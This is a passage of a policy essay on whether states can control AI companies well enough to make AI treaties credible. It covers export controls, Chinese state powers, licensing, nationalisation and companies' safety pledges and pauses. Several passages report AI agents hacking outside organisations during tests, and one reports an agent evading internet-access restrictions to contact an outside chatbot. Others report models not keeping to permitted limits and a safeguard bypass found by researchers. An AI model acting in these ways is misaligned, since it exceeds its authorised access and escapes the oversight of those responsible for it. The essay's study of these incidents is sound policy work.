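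A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent private harm. The duty of due diligence requires it to make reasonable efforts, but not to guarantee a result. In the 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the American border. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, ordered it to pay compensation and set limits on the smelter's emissions. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill in Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires a government to enforce its rules on private operators as well as pass them.

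In a 2011 opinion on private seabed mining, judges of the international sea tribunal said that a state's duty to prevent damage by its companies is stricter for more dangerous activities, but that a state is not liable for the damage if it took all the measures it reasonably should have. Involuntary defection may therefore be lawful. This standard gives little assurance to a rival that wants to be sure nobody trains a certain kind of model, because the other government can meet it even if one of its firms trains such a model.

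The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States already had a private communications satellite, AT&T's Telstar. As a compromise, Article VI allows companies to operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for what those companies do there, as they are for the activities of government agencies. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

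Even so, a company can defy the state that supervises it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four tiny satellites built by an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, because it feared that others couldn't track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The commission fined it $900,000 after the satellites were in orbit.

An AI treaty could copy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and make each government answerable for all frontier training by its companies. It would have to specify which government is responsible when a company based in one country trains a model in another. Governments could no longer excuse a breach by blaming a private firm, which might persuade them to supervise firms more closely, but the clause would not give them the power to do so. A government that lacked this power under its own law would still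 be answerable, because domestic law is no excuse for breaching a treaty.

### What Washington can order, and what limits it

Export controls are the American government's quickest tool. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), a federal court noted that Congress lets the Commerce Secretary restrict exports, re-exports and some in-country transfers. FedEx had objected that it could not police the contents of every parcel, and it lost. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most court review, so a challenger usually has to show that the department clearly exceeded its powers. But export controls govern who receives a technology, and they give the government no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model in the United States for American users.

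The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and demand information about industry. President Biden relied on it in October 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. The act is mainly for getting things made, but a president might try to use its power over scarce materials to keep chips away from an AI laboratory. The courts would probably have to decide whether that was legal.

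Procurement gives the government less leverage over frontier developers than over ordinary defence contractors. Anthropic's military contract is capped at $200 million. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. The contract is worth less than 0.1% of that. Early in 2026 the government wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

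The US Constitution restricts how inspectors could check a company. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The inspector can get one without suspecting a violation, by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan. Random treaty inspections could work the same way, as they do for chemical plants. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, but AI companies have no comparable history of regulation. A treaty can't remove the warrant requirement, because constitutional rights prevail over treaties in American courts.

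Trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker complained that regulators were revealing its research data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking that required compensation if the government had promised confidentiality. No compensation was due for data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure, because it had accepted disclosure as a condition of permission to sell. A government could likewise make an AI licence conditional on inspection. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority also commit a crime, so a treaty would need a law allowing them to share their findings with foreign inspectors.

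Elections have changed policy more abruptly than any of these limits has. Without Congress repealing any statute, President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and in May his administration abandoned a Biden rule on exports of chips and AI models two days before companies had to comply with it.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The models shared an underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

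Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

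Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but called the decision a misunderstanding. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

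The legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department often sends such private letters, known as "is informed" letters, to chip exporters, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), none had been so broad.

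Within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested rival models against the same standard and who would decide when access could resume. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued, claiming that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026).

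Anthropic's technical staff meanwhile met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new model to a small group of partners. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

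In return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government tests. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

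The American government can evidently withdraw a leading model from the market within hours, even if the developer thinks the order is wrong and lawyers doubt that it is legal. This is good evidence that AI companies are subject to state power. But the order to Anthropic stopped sales, which outsiders can see. It did not stop the company from training models or forbid Americans to use the two models it covered. To keep a promise to limit training, the government would need a different power, and probably a new law.

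The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington could bind itself. One official imposed the controls by private letter and lifted them 18 days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not needed to review the letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained the text. This casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that private development has an advantage because governments have to restrain and release companies publicly.

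A foreign government would also have had trouble working out the motive for the order. Kessler said the department had acted on its own assessment of the risk, and pointed to its AI testing centre. Anthropic says the same centre later judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out a company it was already fighting. If Washington had presented the order as proof that it was keeping a promise, a rival could reasonably have wondered whether it would treat a friendlier company the same way.

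Amazon sells its own AI models, and its researchers found the weakness. This somewhat supports the view that private competition makes violations easier to find. But the researchers tested a model that anyone could buy, and they could not have examined one that Anthropic was training in secret.

### What Beijing can order

China has more direct powers over its companies. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Companies test their models against large banks of questions, many about political content. The rules don't cover research or systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't give Beijing a licensing system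 for training, which Washington also lacks.

The Communist Party also works inside companies. The law requires companies to support party branches, and state bodies have bought small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, which gave it the right to appoint a director. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. It also requires agencies to respect people's rights, but companies have no independent court in which to challenge the agencies.

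The Chinese government has punished famous companies severely. In November 2020 it stopped what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in public.

Chinese companies still pursue their own interests. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, although the internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged DeepSeek in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the company went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore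 and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to the American company Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would investigate the sale.

The Chinese government responded to the Didi and Manus deals after the companies had gone ahead with them. It can probably stop any company it is watching, but it doesn't foresee everything its companies will do. It had the same trouble with the small foam makers that used a banned gas for years. A handful of frontier developers should be easier to watch than scattered factories, at least while the developers remain in China.

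### Would a treaty bind only American firms?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that a treaty on AI would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. They argue that American companies would mostly obey because American courts would enforce the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They think Beijing wants a treaty because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms agreements.

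Some evidence supports their view of China. In 2016 Beijing rejected an international tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. In 2015 it promised the United States not to support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. Such attacks declined for a while, but by 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official said that China had gone well outside the limits of the agreement. China's record at the World Trade Organization is less clear. It has usually changed laws and policies that the organization ruled against, but its trading partners complain that it often finds other ways to favour its own companies.

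American law enforces treaties less firmly than Dodge and Hochberg claim. American courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans who had been denied consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that neither the judgment nor his instruction bound Texas. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. Putnam would call this involuntary defection, which happened because the United States is governed by law.

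An American promise can also end lawfully. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. European governments tried to save the agreement, and the European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, rather than risk its business in the United States. Beijing could therefore make its own argument about asymmetry, that a law binds American companies only until an election changes it.

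The historical parallels do not settle much about private ownership. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew of Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, which is a failure of enforcement. Soviet compliance also varied by agreement. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, but under a 1987 treaty with the United States it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors verified the destruction.

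Dodge and Hochberg's argument would be decisive if nobody could detect a Chinese breach. If the United States could detect one within three months and then stop complying itself, it would lose roughly three months' progress. Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months, so that loss would be serious but bearable. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is impossible, because one model serves both civilian and military purposes, companies keep their models secret, and nobody can inspect or cap computing time and engineering talent. They also want Washington to deny China chips and remote computing, which depends on knowing where the chips are and who uses them. They admit that present controls leak, and cite a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly lied about where servers containing Nvidia chips were going.

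Patell and Guest answer a related objection, that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. They say the purpose of reassurance is to protect the United States from a war that a frightened rival might start. A restraint could therefore be worthwhile for Washington even if China gave little in return, which Dodge and Hochberg do not consider. Patell and Guest's argument does not show that China would keep its side of a treaty.

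The remaining asymmetry mostly concerns what happens after a breach. If an American company cheated, the Chinese government could restrain it only through Washington, though an American employee could alert the press. A Chinese employee would take a much greater risk by doing so, and Beijing could protect a company that was cheating on its behalf. But if the party controls companies as tightly as Dodge and Hochberg believe, Beijing could hardly blame a breach on a disobedient company. The United States could treat the breach as China's own act and respond accordingly, even without the proof of control that Article 8 requires.

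### Licensing, partnership and nationalisation

Governments could tighten their hold on AI companies by licensing them, by joining them in a common project or by taking them over.

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before it trained or released a powerful model. Belfield imagines that companies would at first only notify the regulator of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator could also require more tests or safeguards before release. Companies that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips to train such a model.

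Licensing would add most to credibility if Congress wrote the conditions into law and the regulator published its decisions. Rival states could then see whether the regulator ever refused a powerful company, and a president would find the system harder to abandon than an executive order. A licence would also give inspectors a firmer legal right to enter a company's facilities. Licensing would still depend on a regulator willing to refuse companies. Common Dreams, which argues for licensing, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's $518 billion in computing commitments cannot be cancelled. A regulator that forbade a large training run might leave the company paying for chips it could not fully use, and would face heavy pressure to relent.

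Licensing would probably alarm foreign governments least, because states license reactors and medicines without anyone taking it as preparation for war. Foreign governments might worry more if the regulator kept dangerous models from foreigners while allowing them for the country's own armed forces. Kessler's account of the June order is close to this. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing them before release. Cooperation under that threat is already a kind of licensing, with conditions that foreigners can't read.

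A public-private partnership would involve the government directly in AI development. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies gather frontier training at a few secure sites run jointly with companies, and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. Officials would know about every large training run without relying on companies' reports, and one joint project would offer fewer chances of a breach than five competing laboratories. But the partners would also lose competitors that might expose a breach, and the government would gain a direct interest in the project's success.

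Belfield expects an international project to be less adversarial than a race between companies or single countries. His timetable makes this doubtful, because it puts agreements with adversaries last, after the allies have combined their projects. China would see its rivals pool their best chips and researchers well before it received any assurance about how they would use them. Inviting Chinese observers during the pilot stage might reduce China's alarm, but the allies would have to trust the observers with some secrets.

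Buying shares would be a much looser partnership. Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a seat on the board. OpenAI had discussed offering a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking. A treaty that limited training would reduce the stake's value, so owning it could make the government less willing to restrain the company without giving it more power to do so. Foreign governments, which already tend to see AI companies as arms of the state, would have more reason to see them that way.

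Nationalisation would give the state the most control. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not own a technology he considers a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central management. Ownership alone would not settle who is answerable to other states, but a laboratory that became part of a government department would be an organ of the state, so its breaches would count as breaches by the state.

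The American government couldn't take over its AI firms quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Common Dreams cites a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share sale. At that valuation, Anthropic and OpenAI together might cost about $3.4 trillion. The government could buy their computers and models but could not force their researchers to stay, and some might leave for laboratories abroad.

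A state laboratory would remove much of the risk of involuntary defection, but it would make voluntary defection easier to hide, partly because secrecy laws would make employees more reluctant to report it. This might be a good trade-off for a rival that trusted Washington's intentions but doubted its control. It would be a bad one for a rival that doubted Washington's intentions instead, as Beijing seems more likely to do.

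Nationalisation would also cause the most alarm. A government that spent trillions of dollars on AI laboratories would appear to be preparing to use them for national power, whatever it said about safety. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they feared that American AI would threaten their survival. Their fear would be greatest between the takeover and the first inspections, so a government wanting to reassure them would need to agree on the inspections beforehand.

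## How AI companies have kept their own promises

Governments have mostly asked AI companies for promises, which stops short of taking them over. The companies have made several since 2023, none backed by a legal penalty. Some of the best evidence on whether companies can restrain themselves while competing comes from how a company acts once keeping such a promise would hurt its business. The record covers only about three years and mostly concerns American companies.

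### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their systems could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies could leave existing products as they were. Nobody cancelled the promises when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

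At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them.

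Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks. A voluntary promise can therefore lead to a binding rule even if nobody enforces the promise itself.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and protect data, much as the American companies had, but they did not promise to stop at any particular level of risk. The alliance has close ties to the government, so an outsider can't easily tell how voluntary the signatures were.

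### What outsiders could confirm

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

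A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight was about publishing information, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. But a foreign government without inspectors or good intelligence would also have to rely mostly on published evidence, and it would have found none for nearly half of the indicators.

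The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17 percent, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. But it would be a problem for a treaty, because if a state promises to keep a dangerous model from spreading, its rivals will want to know that the model's weights are safe, and companies publish very little about that.

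The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. This is mildly encouraging because these companies compete hardest to build the most capable models. But they also have larger staffs and attract more public attention, and those that signed first may have promised things they were already doing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies on their safety practices in July 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The grades measure general practice, not whether companies kept particular promises. The Chinese companies may also have scored lower partly because they publish less about their internal rules.

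In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with its work, that the team had never received anything like that amount. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list this among several lapses by leading companies, along with rushed releases, the suppression of whistleblowers and safety frameworks that contained no commitments. They blame the shortage of rules and of ways to verify compliance.

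Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a launch, and published one weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise, which it denied. Outsiders could see the delay because the model was on sale. In the OpenAI case, they found out only because insiders talked. This supports the view that private companies struggle to keep breaches secret, though the exposure came too late to help the team.

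### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

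Such clauses could interact to lower safeguards at several companies. Suppose three companies have safeguards that an expert would rate 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. If the two more careful companies both have OpenAI's clause and consider the risk conditions met, they may both drop to about 4, while nothing requires the third to improve. Because they promised to remain more protective, the third company's rating limits how far they may drop. Other governments would at least learn of any change, since the companies must announce it.

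Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's because it did not mention rivals. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The company removed this pledge in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

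Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make it too burdensome to keep.

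Anthropic still has two duties to delay. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires Anthropic to match its competitors' caution if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument. Neither duty covers a close race in which one rival is careless. This could be the usual situation, since Anthropic says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

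Conditional promises can have value. In the earlier game of two laboratories, each may be willing to be careful if it trusts the other to be. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A promise that depends on rivals' safety measures needs some way of observing those measures, because otherwise the company can always say it was unsure.

The weaker policy also has a reasonable defence. A company might gain some credibility from a narrower promise that it will keep, but none from one that everyone expects it to break. President Carter took a similar view at Bonn when he tried not to promise more than he could deliver. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Reiter found that states avoid tying their hands, and companies seem no more eager to do so.

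GovAI agreed with Anthropic that the obstacle is collective action. It concluded that the company should therefore push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts to do so seemed weaker than its own argument required.

How easily companies can rewrite these policies may matter more than what any one version says. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission, and the company does not have to publish the change until the day it takes effect. The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to withstand, and eight days later it released its first model under that standard. It argued that theft of the model by a few employees would not greatly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but a foreign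 government would notice that the change came so soon before the release.

Not every revision weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July the company had added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even when no duty applied. The change left the choice entirely to Anthropic, which soon had to decide whether to pause.

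### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was also concerned that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. It paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

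OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Researchers must have lost time during the pause, and the company may have lost some of its lead, but the pause was short. Outsiders learned about it from OpenAI and had no way to check which computers had stopped.

The blogger thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company found out only after the attack. Putnam's involuntary defection could therefore also occur inside a company. Even if a government controlled its companies and the companies wanted to comply, an AI system could still do something forbidden without anyone noticing.

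In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It later said it had paused despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

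Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. This is perhaps the costliest of OpenAI's decisions, since it gave up sales of a finished or nearly finished product. It is also easier to check, because customers can see whether a model is on the market. But they can't see whether OpenAI uses it internally, which would matter a great deal if the model could help to build its successor.

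Anthropic made smaller sacrifices in August, after it found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses and OpenAI's followed serious failures, so they show that companies will react to an incident but are weaker evidence of whether companies would stop before one.

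Anthropic revealed its next delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay about slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

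Anthropic has reportedly committed $518 billion to computing over ten years, an average of about $1 billion a week, so six weeks of computing would cost about $6 billion. The delay must cost Anthropic much less than that, because it can use the computers for other work in the meantime.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin, and the company decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept bringing out products on schedule. It had released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, although index funds were also due to buy them that day.

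Yet Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Anthropic listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. That makes the delay more believable, and it is why even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. A state laboratory would have no shareholders to inform, so the case gives modest support to the idea that private ownership makes restraint more visible, though a prospectus is weaker evidence than an inspection.

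Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A statutory wait would be longer, but Anthropic could obey it more easily because it would also bind competitors.

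### The call for a common slowdown

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks", according to Reece (2026). Because the letter came from staff, the companies gave up nothing and made no commitment. But it does show that some of the people best placed to notice a broken promise want their employers to be able to slow down.

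On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which it could introduce without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and pledged to match the commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and took this as a sign that companies can exercise restraint on their own.

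Embedded evaluators could make the other promises easier to check. How much they help will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they may see and what they may publish. Sofi compares the weapons specialists whom AI companies employ to treaty inspectors, except that their employer can overrule or dismiss them. An embedded evaluator could easily end up in the same position.

Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports are a partial template for verifying international commitments. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for income or reputation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice, and the reviewer may publish its disagreements. But reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. A foreign government checking a limit on training would particularly want to know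 the cost and size, so evaluators bound by similar rules could reassure the public but would be of little help in verifying a treaty.

After its September pause, OpenAI proposed its own set of limits for all AI developers. According to RBC-Ukraine, it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new threshold of capability, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems' behaviour. A shared rule would keep cautious companies from losing business to careless ones. OpenAI added that it would rather give up superhuman AI than risk losing control of humanity's future, and asked other leading laboratories to accept the same principle. This wording is stronger than that of its 2025 framework, but a company gives up nothing by stating a principle.

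Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic also spurs rivals to build more powerful systems. Both effects could be real. Practices that help a company recruit staff or win customers should spread this way, but a long pause probably won't, because it helps competitors.

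### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
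- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no regulatory requirements. Zuckerberg, who had resisted a common slowdown, praised the accord as a significant step. It was easier for him to accept because the companies agreed to control their models, not to build them more slowly.

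Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public verification. The accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since most of them build frontier models, but it does poorly on precision and public verification. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a test that favors its models. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm calls this part of the accord a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, although her firm sells accredited assessments of AI and would gain from stricter rules.

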